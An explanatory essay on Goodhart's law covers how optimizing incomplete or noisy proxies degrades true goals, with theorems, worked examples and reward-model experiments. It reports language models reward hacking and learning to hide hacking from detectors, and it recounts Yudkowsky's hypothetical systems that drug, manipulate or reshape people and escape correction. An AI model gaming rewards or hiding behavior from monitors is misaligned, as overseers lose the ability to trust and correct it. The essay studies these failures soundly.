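The budget of 100 represents users' limited attention and screen space. Because the attributes are squared, each further point of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. For example, raising $A$ from 3 to 4 uses 7 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and, for simplicity, that the optimizer always keeps $A$ equal to $B$ and $C$ equal to $D$. The site starts with a chronological feed, which is diverse and good for the community but earns little, so $A$ and $B$ are at 3 while $C$ and $D$ are at 6. The last column of the table shows the exchange rate, which is how much $A$ and $B$ would each gain per point if the optimizer took slightly more from $C$ and $D$.

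| $C$ and $D$ (each) | $A$ and $B$ (each) | Proxy | Goal | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (start) | 3 | 6 | 18 | no trade needed |
| 6 | 3.74 | 7.48 | 19.48 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 12.81 | 18.81 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 7 | 14 | 16 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 0 |

The site initially uses only 90 of its 100 units, so the optimizer can raise $A$ and $B$ to 3.74 without lowering $C$ or $D$, and the goal rises by as much as the proxy. Filling empty screen space with something worth reading would be a gain of this kind.

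Once the budget is fully used, $A$ and $B$ can rise only if $C$ or $D$ falls. At first these trades raise the goal. When $C$ and $D$ are at 6, a small cut to each adds 1.6 times as much to $A$ and $B$, so the feed gains more engagement than it loses in diversity. The goal peaks at 20, the highest value the budget allows, when all four attributes are at 5.

After that, the same kind of trade lowers the goal, because each cut raises the proxy by less than the one before. Cutting $C$ and $D$ from 5 to 3 still raises the proxy by 2.81 points, but it takes 4 points from the goal. The final step removes the last point from both diversity and community well-being, which raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers the goal by a net 1.86.

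At every stage, the optimizer makes any trade that raises $A + B$ at all, so it stops only when the exchange rate reaches 0. Someone pursuing the goal would stop when the rate fell to 1. All the damage happens between these two stopping points, and a weak optimizer may never reach that range. If a small team with little time got the proxy to 9 or 10 before giving up, the site's owners could reasonably conclude that $A + B$ was an excellent metric. Even when the proxy reaches 13.36, about 90 percent of the way from its starting value to its maximum, the goal has only fallen back to its original 18, so the site ends up worse than it started only if optimization continues into the last tenth of the possible gain.

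Choosing a different pair of attributes wouldn't help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their version of the example with every possible pair, and the users and designers eventually lost utility every time.

A metric can work well for a while and then fail only if the exchange rate between attributes gets worse. If the rate stays constant, either every trade raises utility or every trade lowers it. Neth gives an example with a constant rate, in which the budget is $x + y \leq 5$, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the goal is $x + 2y$. If the proxy is $y$, the optimizer gives up all of $x$, which is the best possible result because each unit of $x$ given up allows a unit of $y$ that is worth twice as much. If the proxy were $x$ instead, every trade would lower utility.

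Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this with the sensitivity of an attribute, which is roughly how much utility people gain from putting slightly more resources into it. Sensitivity usually falls as an attribute grows, either because people value further increases less or because those increases require more resources. At the start, extra resources do the most good when put into $A$ and $B$, so these attributes are a sensible choice for the proxy. By the time they reach 7, extra resources do the least good there, so optimizing the proxy has removed the reason for choosing it.

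### Small differences in the proxy

In the website example, a stronger optimizer is one that gets further along the same path. Strength can also mean being more selective among possible states. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use a number $k$ for optimizing power. With no power, the optimizer leaves the probabilities of the different states as they were. As its power grows, the expected value of the proxy never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability goes to states where the proxy is close to its maximum. One optimizer that fits this definition multiplies the initial probability $p(s)$ of each state by a factor that grows with the proxy:

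$$\Pr(s) \propto p(s)\, e^{k \hat{u}(s)}$$

In the last two rows of the table, the proxy is 14 and 14.14. If the two states are equally likely to begin with, an optimizer with $k = 1$ favors the higher proxy by odds of only 1.15 to 1. With $k = 50$, the odds are about 1,220 to 1, so the optimizer almost always chooses the state with the slightly higher proxy, where the goal is 1.86 lower.

Differences this small matter when schools compete for money and the top score wins. If cutting the last music lesson raises a school's average score by a tenth of a point, that gain can decide which school gets the money.

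### When is the damage unlimited?

The website's losses are limited because no attribute can fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when an incomplete proxy can make people arbitrarily worse off. Their Theorem 2 gives the exact condition, and another of Neth's examples illustrates it.

Suppose the goal is $x + y$, where $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty, but the proxy includes only happiness. The budget is $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$. If beauty can't fall below 0, the optimizer ends with $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$, so the goal is 4.25. If the floor for beauty is $-5$, happiness rises slightly to 4.32, and the goal falls to $-0.68$. If the floor is $-10$, happiness is still about 4.32, and the goal falls to $-5.68$. Happiness can never rise above 4.33, but the goal can fall arbitrarily low as the floor is lowered.

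This result comes from a compactness condition. A set is compact here if it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. For any level of utility, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider all the states that reach at least that level and are possible with the available resources, ignoring the floors, and require this set to be compact. Someone who keeps changing the world in one direction must then eventually either run out of resources or reach a state worse than that level.

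If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy leaves utility at or below any given level, as long as the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem also shows that this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy when the condition does not hold.

The proof uses the same trade as Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that one state has the highest proxy value among the feasible states with at least the chosen level of utility. If the floor is low enough, an optimizer can start from that state, lower an omitted attribute further, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state at or above the chosen utility level, so an optimizer that keeps raising the proxy must eventually fall below that level.

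Neth's example with constant exchange rates doesn't meet the condition. One can lower $x$ forever and keep $x + 2y$ at 4 by raising $y$ half as fast, so the set of good enough states is unbounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give simpler conditions that together guarantee compactness. The value and cost of each attribute must not depend on the levels of the others, each unit must cost at least some minimum amount, and the benefit from spending more on an attribute must shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. The last two are plausible for many things people value. The first is less plausible, since a diverse feed may be worth more to a healthy community than to a hostile one, but the full theorem doesn't require it.

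### Two problems with compactness

Neth objects that a floor may prevent the harm. In the happiness and beauty example with a floor of 0, the optimizer always ends with a goal value of 4.25. A world that starts at $(3, 3)$, where the goal value is 6, is worse off, but one that starts at $(2, 2)$, where it is 4, gains a little from maximizing happiness alone. Compactness holds in both cases. Neth also describes a variant in which the omitted attribute takes so many resources to increase, and adds so little to the goal by comparison, that the best feasible state has it at its floor anyway.

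So a designer can't tell from Theorem 2 alone whether a particular proxy will do harm. That depends on how low the floors are, which varies a great deal. A school can't offer less than zero hours of music, but it is much less clear how low the well-being of an online community can fall.

Neth also argues that compactness excludes reasonable utility functions. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, every feasible state is at least as good as that limit, so the set of states that are good enough at that level is the whole feasible set. Without floors, this set extends downward forever, so it isn't compact. The basic problem remains even then. Neth applies a function to $x + y$ that squeezes its values into the range between 0 and 1 but preserves the ranking of states. The best state still has happiness and beauty at 3.32 each, and maximizing happiness still leads to a state with no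 beauty.

This objection is correct, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to find when outcomes can become arbitrarily bad, and that cannot happen in a world with a worst possible outcome. Most purposes require only a weaker result. The ministry, for example, wants to know whether its schools will end up worse than they are now.

### Conditions for ending up worse off

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that address this more directly. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires at least one omitted attribute to be above its floor in every feasible state that maximizes the goal. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy leaves all omitted attributes at their floors, so it can't also maximize the goal.

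He defends Minimal Balance by comparing attributes to people dividing a fixed sum of money, where the omitted attributes are people who couldn't come to the meeting. A fair division probably wouldn't leave all of them with nothing. The website satisfies Minimal Balance because its best state has diversity and community well-being at 5.

However, a result can be worse than the best possible one and still improve on the present state $s_0$. The Actual Balance condition therefore requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor in $s_0$, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than $s_0$. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximizing the proxy ends in a worse state than doing nothing.

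The website also satisfies this condition. If diversity falls to 0, the site does best by dividing the whole budget equally among the other three attributes. Each is then 5.77, and the goal is 17.32, below the initial 18. The optimizer also drives community well-being to 0, so it ends even lower, at 14.14.

Whether the optimizer does harm depends on the starting point as well as the proxy. If all four attributes start at 3, the goal starts at 12, and the same optimizer raises it to 14.14. If $A$ and $B$ start at 3 and $C$ and $D$ at 5, the goal starts at 16, and the optimizer does harm by lowering it to 14.14. This harm occurs even though Actual Balance does not hold, since a state without diversity can still be worth 17.32. Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it.

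Actual Balance assumes that losing some omitted attribute entirely would be worse than the present. This is close to the conclusion, but Theorem 1 is still needed to show that the optimizer will remove that attribute. In practice, people can judge whether the condition holds without knowing the true utility function, because they only need to rank states as better or worse. Compactness also depends on how much better or worse the states are. For example, a headteacher could ask whether her school would be better than it is now if no child wanted to read but everything else were as good as the budget allowed. If the answer is no, maximizing test scores will end badly, provided that the desire to read competes with scores for lesson time.

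Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, using a model that has no list of attributes and no shared budget. They compare two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about its environment, like a robot running on an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second understands its environment extremely well and maximizes an arbitrary reward, and it may rearrange the world in ways nobody wanted. Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold between these two outcomes.

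Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed proxy for good outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless the designer provides more information about the true reward than is practical. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. This matches the website example, where the goal first rises and then falls.

All rewards in this model lie between $-1$ and 1, so Neth's objection about bounded utilities doesn't apply to it. But Marklund and colleagues make a strong assumption of their own, that most possible outcomes are worth close to nothing while the present is worth a good deal more. This assumption has much the same role as Actual Balance, because both arguments require that the present contains valuable things that an optimizer with the wrong objective would not preserve. Both are less persuasive to someone who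 thinks little in the present is worth preserving.

### Can an omission do harm without strong optimization?

In the model, an omission can do harm even under weak optimization, so a rough proxy isn't always safe when the stakes are low. Neth calls a proxy locally valid if, close to the starting point, raising it also raises the goal. The proxy $A + B$ is locally valid for a site that starts with a diverse feed and little revenue. It isn't locally valid for a site with the opposite problem, where $A$ and $B$ start at 6 and $C$ and $D$ at 3.74. This site already uses its whole budget, and each point it takes from $C$ and $D$ adds only 0.62 to $A$ and $B$, so even the weakest optimizer makes the site worse from the first step.

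Some real proxies do harm from the start. One example is an American health-care algorithm that chose patients for extra help by their expected costs, which left out illness that nobody had paid to treat.

Harm can also come early if the optimizer is wasteful. The order in the table, with unused capacity first and bad trades last, assumes that the optimizer reduces diversity only when it needs the resources, which the basic model doesn't guarantee. From the original starting point, an optimizer could raise $A$ and $B$ from 3 to 3.1 while cutting $C$ and $D$ to 0. The proxy would rise by 0.2 while the goal fell from 18 to 6.2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a designer must guard against every possible optimizer, including wasteful ones, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They get more useful results by assuming an efficient optimizer, which makes only sacrifices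 that help the proxy.

Both theorems describe where optimization ends, but not how long it takes to get there. Neth quotes Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", but adds that it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxies fail. Other people may also stop the optimizer from reaching that end. For example, parents who like the school orchestra can stop a headteacher from cutting the last music lesson. Neth accepts that the optimizer's lack of control can prevent the worst outcomes, but warns against relying on it.

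People may not notice when an omission starts to do harm. The website's designers could avoid all the damage by stopping or switching to a new proxy when the goal reached 20. But they chose $A + B$ because they couldn't easily measure the rest. The figure they can see rises from 6 to 7.48, 10, 12.81, 14 and then 14.14, which looks like steady progress.

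## Can a metric that is almost right still fail at the extremes?

The website's proxy left out two of the four things its designers cared about, so the harm from maximizing it is not very surprising. Many metrics are much closer to the goal. A test might rank nearly all schools correctly, and a reward model's ratings might match those of careful judges on 99 answers out of 100. But someone who keeps only the highest-scoring options will tend to keep ones whose scores are much too high, so a metric's average accuracy is a poor predictor of what happens when people maximize it.

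### When half the gain is error

One way to study this is to write each option's score as the goal plus an error:

$$M = G + X$$

An option could be a teaching plan, a job applicant or a chatbot's answer. $G$ is how good the option really is, $M$ is its score, and $X$ is the difference between them, whatever its cause. Optimization pressure grows as people raise the cutoff for $M$ or pick the highest-scoring option from a larger set.

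Suppose $G$ and $X$ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the ministry scores 1,000 teaching plans and adopts the one with the highest score, that score will average about 4.58. On average, only half of it is real, because $G$ and $X$ have the same distribution and so contribute equally to a high total.

| Plans compared | Score of the top plan | Its goal value | Goal value with a perfect metric |
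|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

This is regressional failure, the first of Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. The ministry gets half of what the score seemed to promise, and its shortfall against a perfect metric grows from 0.95 to 1.42 as the search widens. But the goal rises too, so the ministry should still adopt the plan with the highest score. It should just expect less from it:

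$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\, m$$

If the error had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, its variance would be 0.25, and the goal would account for 80 percent of a high score.

The score does become less reliable for ranking the best plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that with normal distributions, the correlation between score and goal among the top options falls to zero as the cutoff rises, but extremely slowly. In the ministry's case, the correlation is 0.71 among all plans, 0.24 among those that score above 4.58, and 0.18 among those above 6.88. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign because the goal still grows without limit.

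*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that, even without normal distributions, stricter selection on a proxy raises the expected value of the goal without limit if the proxy's error is independent of the goal, there is no upper limit to how good an option can be, and large errors become rare fast enough. The last condition holds when the chance of an error above $t + 1$, divided by the chance of an error above $t$, approaches zero as $t$ grows.

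### Errors with heavy tails

Some quantities, such as financial returns, take extreme values much more often than a normal distribution would predict. A distribution is called heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

Suppose the goal is still normally distributed, but the error is now always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. This error has a variance of 0.75, so the correlation between score and goal across all plans is slightly higher than before, at 0.76. But the top-scoring plans are much worse. Plans that score 5 have an average goal value of about 1.1. The average falls to about 0.4 at a score of 10 and to 0.04 at a score of 100, which is hardly better than picking a plan at random.

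A score of 100 requires an error of nearly 100, since a normally distributed goal value hardly ever exceeds 5. A good plan with a goal value of 2 needs an error of only 98, but this barely helps, because errors above 98 are just 6 percent more common than errors above 100. With normally distributed errors, the same 2 points help far more. The plan then needs an error of only 2.58 to score 4.58, and errors above 2.58 are more than 2,000 times as common as errors above 4.58.

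Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. If the error is independent of the goal and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the definition above), and extreme goal values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, then as the cutoff rises, the expected goal value of the selected options eventually returns to the average for all options. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is no worse on average than choosing at random.

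The result depends on how the tail of the goal's distribution compares with the tail of the error's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when both tails are heavy but the goal's is heavier, the correlation between the metric and the goal among the top options approaches 1. So when a few options are enormously better than the rest, selecting by even a noisy metric can find them. When the goal can only lie between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law like the one above, the average goal value rises at first as selection gets stronger, then drops sharply towards its starting level.

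Their rough guide for such cases is that, with a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, keeping less than the top 49 percent may already be counterproductive, and safely keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply to all heavy tails. In another of their examples, the goal is also heavy-tailed, though less so than the error, and selection starts to do harm only at around the top one in four million.

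### What two reward models looked like

Kwa and colleagues also tried to find out which case applies to AI training. They examined two openly available reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could point to a heavy tail.

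Random samples reveal little about the far end of a distribution, so the study also used a search program that altered sequences step by step to raise Starling's score. The highest-scoring sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for Llama's usual output, and Llama would almost never write that sequence.

This is some evidence for light tails, although it concerns the score rather than the error itself. A light-tailed score could contain a heavy-tailed error only if extreme values of the goal cancelled it out, which seems unlikely. The evidence is also limited because the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and both models are small.

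The finding seems to conflict with earlier experiments, in which answers eventually got worse when developers optimized hard against small reward models. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, the goal should keep rising. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of the goal. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments had them.

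### Why an omission is worse than random error

If a proxy's errors are independent of the goal, bad options are no more likely to be overrated than good ones. Omitting an attribute usually breaks this assumption. The website's proxy omits diversity ($C$) and community well-being ($D$), so its error is $-(C + D)$. Because the attributes share a budget, this error increases as the proxy approaches its maximum.

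As the website's proxy rises from 10 to its maximum of 14.14, the error increases by 10 and the goal falls by 5.86. The increase in error is therefore larger than the proxy's total gain of 4.14, even though nothing in the example is heavy-tailed.

The same thing can happen when an omitted attribute is strongly and positively correlated with the proxy. Suppose schools vary in mathematics results, $x$, and in their pupils' love of reading, $y$. Both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The goal is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, and limited time rules out any school with $x^2 + y^2 > 25$. Ordinary schools are nowhere near this limit. Schools with $x = 3$ have an average $y$ of 2.4, so the goal averages 5.4. At $x = 4$ the limit starts to matter, and the goal averages about 6.6. At $x = 5$ the limit forces $y$ to be 0, so the goal falls to 5.

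This is an example of extremal failure. The correlation of 0.8 accurately describes ordinary schools, but near the frontier the limit on time determines $y$. Fewer than one school in a trillion would exceed $x = 4.9$ by chance, so no survey could reveal the problem, but someone who designs schools to maximize $x$ could still reach such values.

Dependence between the metric's error and the goal can cause failure even without such a limit. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, goal values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The metric is exact for options with goal values below $-1$ or above 1, but for those in between it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. An option with a goal value above 1 can score 10 only if that value is 10, which is ten standard deviations above the mean. An option with a goal value of 1 can score 10 with an error of 9, which is only four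 and a half standard deviations. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to options with goal values between $-1$ and 1. Kwa and colleagues say the expected goal value approaches 0 as the score rises. The limit should be 1, because the options near the top of that range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Their point still holds, since the expected goal value stops growing.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case with a worse ending. The goal averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and the worse an option is, the larger its error tends to be. In one version, options that score above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.0001. They distinguish four outcomes by what happens under ever stricter selection:

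| Outcome | What happens to the goal | Correlation among top options |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

Under these definitions, independent heavy-tailed errors give a weak effect, because the goal only returns to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more broadly, for any case where score and goal become negatively correlated among the top options, so the same example can have different labels in the two papers. In their worst case, stricter selection lowers the expected goal without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance for good and bad options. This happens because the error has a heavier tail for worse options.

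El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its user likes. They scored 100,000 versions of it with a formula for user satisfaction that was correct except for one number, which understated how strongly past suggestions shift the user's taste. The correlation between the score and true satisfaction was 0.8. The best version had a true satisfaction value of 56,539, while the version with the highest score had a value of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that picking the version with the highest score can lose 98 percent of the attainable value even when the score correlates well with the goal.

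*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from these results that the strong regime, where further optimization works against the goal, is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The paper argues that nobody can measure the error's tail in advance because nobody can write the goal down, and that a proxy for complicated human preferences leaves many dimensions along which the error can grow.

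The second argument has some force, because omitted attributes that compete for resources produce the harmful kind of dependence. The first argument shows only that developers don't know which regime they are in, which is no reason to assume the worst one. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover specific families of distributions. They propose limiting optimization as a precaution, which someone could support without believing that the strong regime is the most likely.

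### One wrong value among many right ones

A designer might avoid these problems by checking the proxy against the goal in every kind of situation and allowing almost no disagreement. Cross and colleagues examine how strict this check would have to be. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it with ever greater power always drives the true value to the lowest level of any state. This is much worse than the return to the average that Kwa and colleagues describe.

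The first model has a finite number of states, and people and the agent each give every state a value from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the check if its values differ from people's in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight, and the trains crash if both turn.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
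|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings, but it will still choose the crash. It would pass a check that allows a quarter of the values to be wrong. More generally, if people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any check that allows even one wrong value. With 20 switches instead of two, there are 1,048,576 settings, and an agent could be right about all but one of them and still prefer the worst.

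The result is milder if people regard some states as perfect. A proxy that rates even one of these correctly gives it the top score, so an optimizer might choose that state, and disaster is no longer certain. To be catastrophic in this strict sense, the proxy must be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, the proxy must have at least 101 wrong values.

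The second model is harder to escape. Here the world has $n$ continuous degrees of freedom, each running from 0 to 1, and the true value function $f$ and the proxy $g$ vary smoothly enough to have no sudden jumps. Designers sample states at random and accept the proxy if

$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x) - f(x)| > \alpha\,\big] < \beta$$

so that errors larger than the tolerance $\alpha$ are rarer than $\beta$. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy passes this test however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, and whatever $f$ is.

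The proof constructs such a proxy from $f$. It starts with a state $b$ where $f$ equals 0, the worst possible value. It then trims the highest and lowest values of $f$ by less than $\alpha$, so that no state has the top value of 1, and adds a thin spike at $b$ whose tip reaches 1. A second spike, pointing down to 0 at some other state, keeps the proxy on the same scale as $f$. Both spikes are so thin that a randomly sampled state falls inside either of them with probability less than $\beta$. The resulting proxy passes the test, but its only maximum is at $b$, where $f$ is lowest.

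The spike needn't be very thin if the world is complicated. With ten degrees of freedom, a ball of radius 0.1 fills less than a billionth of the space, so a test on a million random states would almost certainly miss it, and a weak optimizer probably would too.

### Does training produce such proxies?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) objects to the idea that a small error in an AI system's values would be disastrous. She points out that Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value remove a whole component, such as boredom. They show that value is lost when a component is missing entirely, but they reveal little about the smaller errors of a system that learns from many examples.

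Grace says that someone who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose. Machine-learning systems trained on many photographs rarely make that kind of mistake. Grace shows eight generated faces that she says she did not handpick. She notes that almost none of the faces on the site they came from look anatomically odd, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thinks AI might carry out her values better than she does if it learned them as well as it has learned faces.

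She adds that people's values differ, and that the same person might reach different values depending on how their reflection happened to go. Leaving the future to an AI system whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other human. An argument for disaster therefore has to show that training misses by too much, and nobody knows where that threshold is. She allows that the miss could be arbitrarily large if a system only pretended to share its trainers' values.

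Grace also asked for a concrete example of a utility function that an AI system would have after a lot of training and that is very close to a human one but still disastrous. The spike is both close and disastrous, but Cross and colleagues don't claim that training would produce it. They call their construction "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned. They prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

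Estimating the likelihood of an isolated spike requires a probability distribution over the proxies that training can produce. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that machine learning tends to favor simple functions, which might make such a spike improbable. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and they note that changing the language can make the probability of any particular function almost as large or small as one likes.

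The face comparison also has a gap, because a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer looks for the option with the highest score. A closer comparison would be to search for the image that a network rates as most face-like and check whether it is a face. People are also very good at recognizing faces, and probably much worse at recognizing a good school system or a good future. If its training examples contain mistakes about what is good, a system can learn them accurately and still be wrong.

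Grace's objection applies to learned proxies, so it does little to support the ministry's test, which leaves out the desire to read just as the child's drawing leaves out the nose.

Testing learned proxies requires checking how good their highest-scoring options are. Developers could train several hundred reward models from different random starting points, select more and more strictly with each one, and ask careful judges who had no part in the training to rate the winners. If Grace is right, most runs should resemble the normal case, where the winners are worse than their scores suggest but keep improving as selection gets stricter. If dangerous proxies are common, the ratings should collapse in many runs, including some where the reward model had passed its ordinary accuracy tests. Developers could also check whether collapses become rarer with more training data, since Grace expects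 more data to narrow the gap between AI and human values.

If 300 independent runs produced no collapse, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent. That estimate would apply only to optimizers about as strong as those tested and to options the judges could evaluate. A search through a million answers might never reach a spike that a more capable system would find.

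## Why is it hard to predict how a metric will fail?

Someone who relies on an incomplete metric might want to predict whether it will fail, when and how. These predictions get harder in roughly that order.

Neth's Actual Balance condition sometimes lets people predict that a metric will fail without knowing much about the optimizer. They only have to judge whether losing an omitted attribute entirely would be worse than the present situation. The timing of the failure is harder to predict because it depends on how strong the optimizer is and how quickly it improves.

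Language models trained on automatically checked rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, sometimes learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *SimHack* (2026) describes a way to predict when hacking will set in, using a small number of earlier training runs to simulate a new one before it begins. The onset is the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled attempts involve hacking. The prediction takes the whole training recipe into account because the model's initial tendency to hack is not enough to predict the onset.

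This kind of forecast depends on detecting hacking, and a detector can count only the kinds of hacking it is able to identify. So even the timing is predictable mainly for kinds of failure that someone already knows about.

To predict how a metric will fail, someone has to work out which option scores highest on it, which is the job they gave the optimizer. In 1997 people could predict that Deep Blue would find strong moves, but anyone who could predict which moves could have played as well as it did. A strong optimizer is useful because it finds options people wouldn't have found, and this also makes its bad options hard to foresee.

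### The best option may be one that nobody considered

Yudkowsky gave names to several versions of this problem on Arbital, a reference website. He calls one of them an unforeseen maximum. In the definition in Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, a programmer considers a set of options and finds that one of them, $\pi_1$, has the highest expected value on the proxy $U$. She also thinks $\pi_1$ is good by her own standard, $V$, so she decides to build an AI system that maximizes $U$. But the system searches a larger set of options. That set contains an option $\pi_0$ that she never considered, with

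$$E[U \mid \pi_0] > E[U \mid \pi_1]$$

and $\pi_0$ is much worse than $\pi_1$ by her standard, or even harmful. The programmer may have ranked every option on her own list correctly. Her mistake was to treat the list as complete.

Yudkowsky's example comes from a 2009 talk by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI system should maximize its gain in compressing the data from its senses. Discovering a pattern lets the system describe the same data more briefly, so Schmidhuber expected this goal to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky suggested that it would instead lead the system to build a device that encrypts a very regular string of digits and later reveals the key. A million encrypted digits look random, so they take about a million bits to store. Once the system has the key, it can store them in a few hundred bits. It could repeat this forever without learning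 anything about the universe.

Thinking longer may not help much. Yudkowsky suggests that people search for normal options they would like, so a second hour of thought tends to produce more of the same kind. Schmidhuber may have missed the encryption device because it is strange and nobody would want it.

Tests also reveal only what a system does with the options it has at the time, when it may be too weak to find or carry out $\pi_0$. A learned proxy has the same problem, because its training data come from situations that people or existing systems have already produced.

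### Why the best option is often an extreme one

Edge instantiation is a specific kind of unforeseen maximum. Yudkowsky uses the term in Arbital's *Edge instantiation* for cases where the highest-scoring option lies at an extreme of what is possible and looks like a very unnatural example of what the designer meant, or not an example at all.

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The size of a face is an omitted attribute that uses up matter, so a system maximizing the number of faces from a fixed amount of matter would make each one as small as it can. Halving a face's height, width and depth leaves enough material for eight faces instead of one.

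The vagueness of the word "smile" is therefore only part of the problem. A system that picked at random among things resembling smiles might produce cartoons or statues, but a maximizer reliably picks whichever version takes the fewest resources to multiply.

Capping the score may not help either. In another example, an AI system gets a score of 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Although the system can't score more than 1, it can still make a score of 1 more likely. If building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron raises that probability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, the system builds them and may flood the room.

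### Why patching one failure leads to the next

After a designer discovers and forbids a bad option, the system may choose a similar one that the ban doesn't cover, which Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, he imagines an AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that.

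Suppose the system expects 20 points from telling jokes, 100 from heroin and 99 from cocaine. The penalty lowers heroin to 0, but the system then switches to cocaine. To get it back to telling jokes, the programmers must block every option worth more than 20 points.

There is reason to expect the replacement behavior to resemble the forbidden one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the forbidden behavior probably had a high value under the system's reward, or the system wouldn't have attempted it. Similar behaviors are likely to share whatever produced that value.

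In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers go on to ban all the listed drugs, then new drugs, then machines that administer drugs. The system then plans to pay humans to administer them, and to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty it goes back to taking out the garbage, and everything looks fine, but it has stopped only because it hasn't yet found a better plan. Later it discovers that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer change its goal.

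This pattern requires a system that searches for high scores, a setting too complicated for anyone to check every alternative, and a goal that nobody has specified exactly. In tic-tac-toe, a designer could ban the center square and check the other eight. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its designers can state exactly what counts as winning, so they don't need an endless series of patches. Neither solution works for people's values. Yudkowsky notes that companies respond to laws in a similar way, often switching to the closest legal alternative when a government bans a profitable practice.

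A commenter in the page's discussion objects that nobody is likely to build a system that maximizes a simple goal minus a few penalties, because the design looks "totally doomed". The commenter argues that reasonable researchers would look for designs that don't maximize an explicit goal at all. This is a good reason to doubt the heroin story as a forecast, but developers do add penalties to rewards. *SimHack* cites evidence that when developers include a hacking detector in the reward, models may learn to hide their hacking from it. The hidden hacking is very similar to the hacking that the penalty was meant to stop.

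### An experiment with stronger and weaker optimizers

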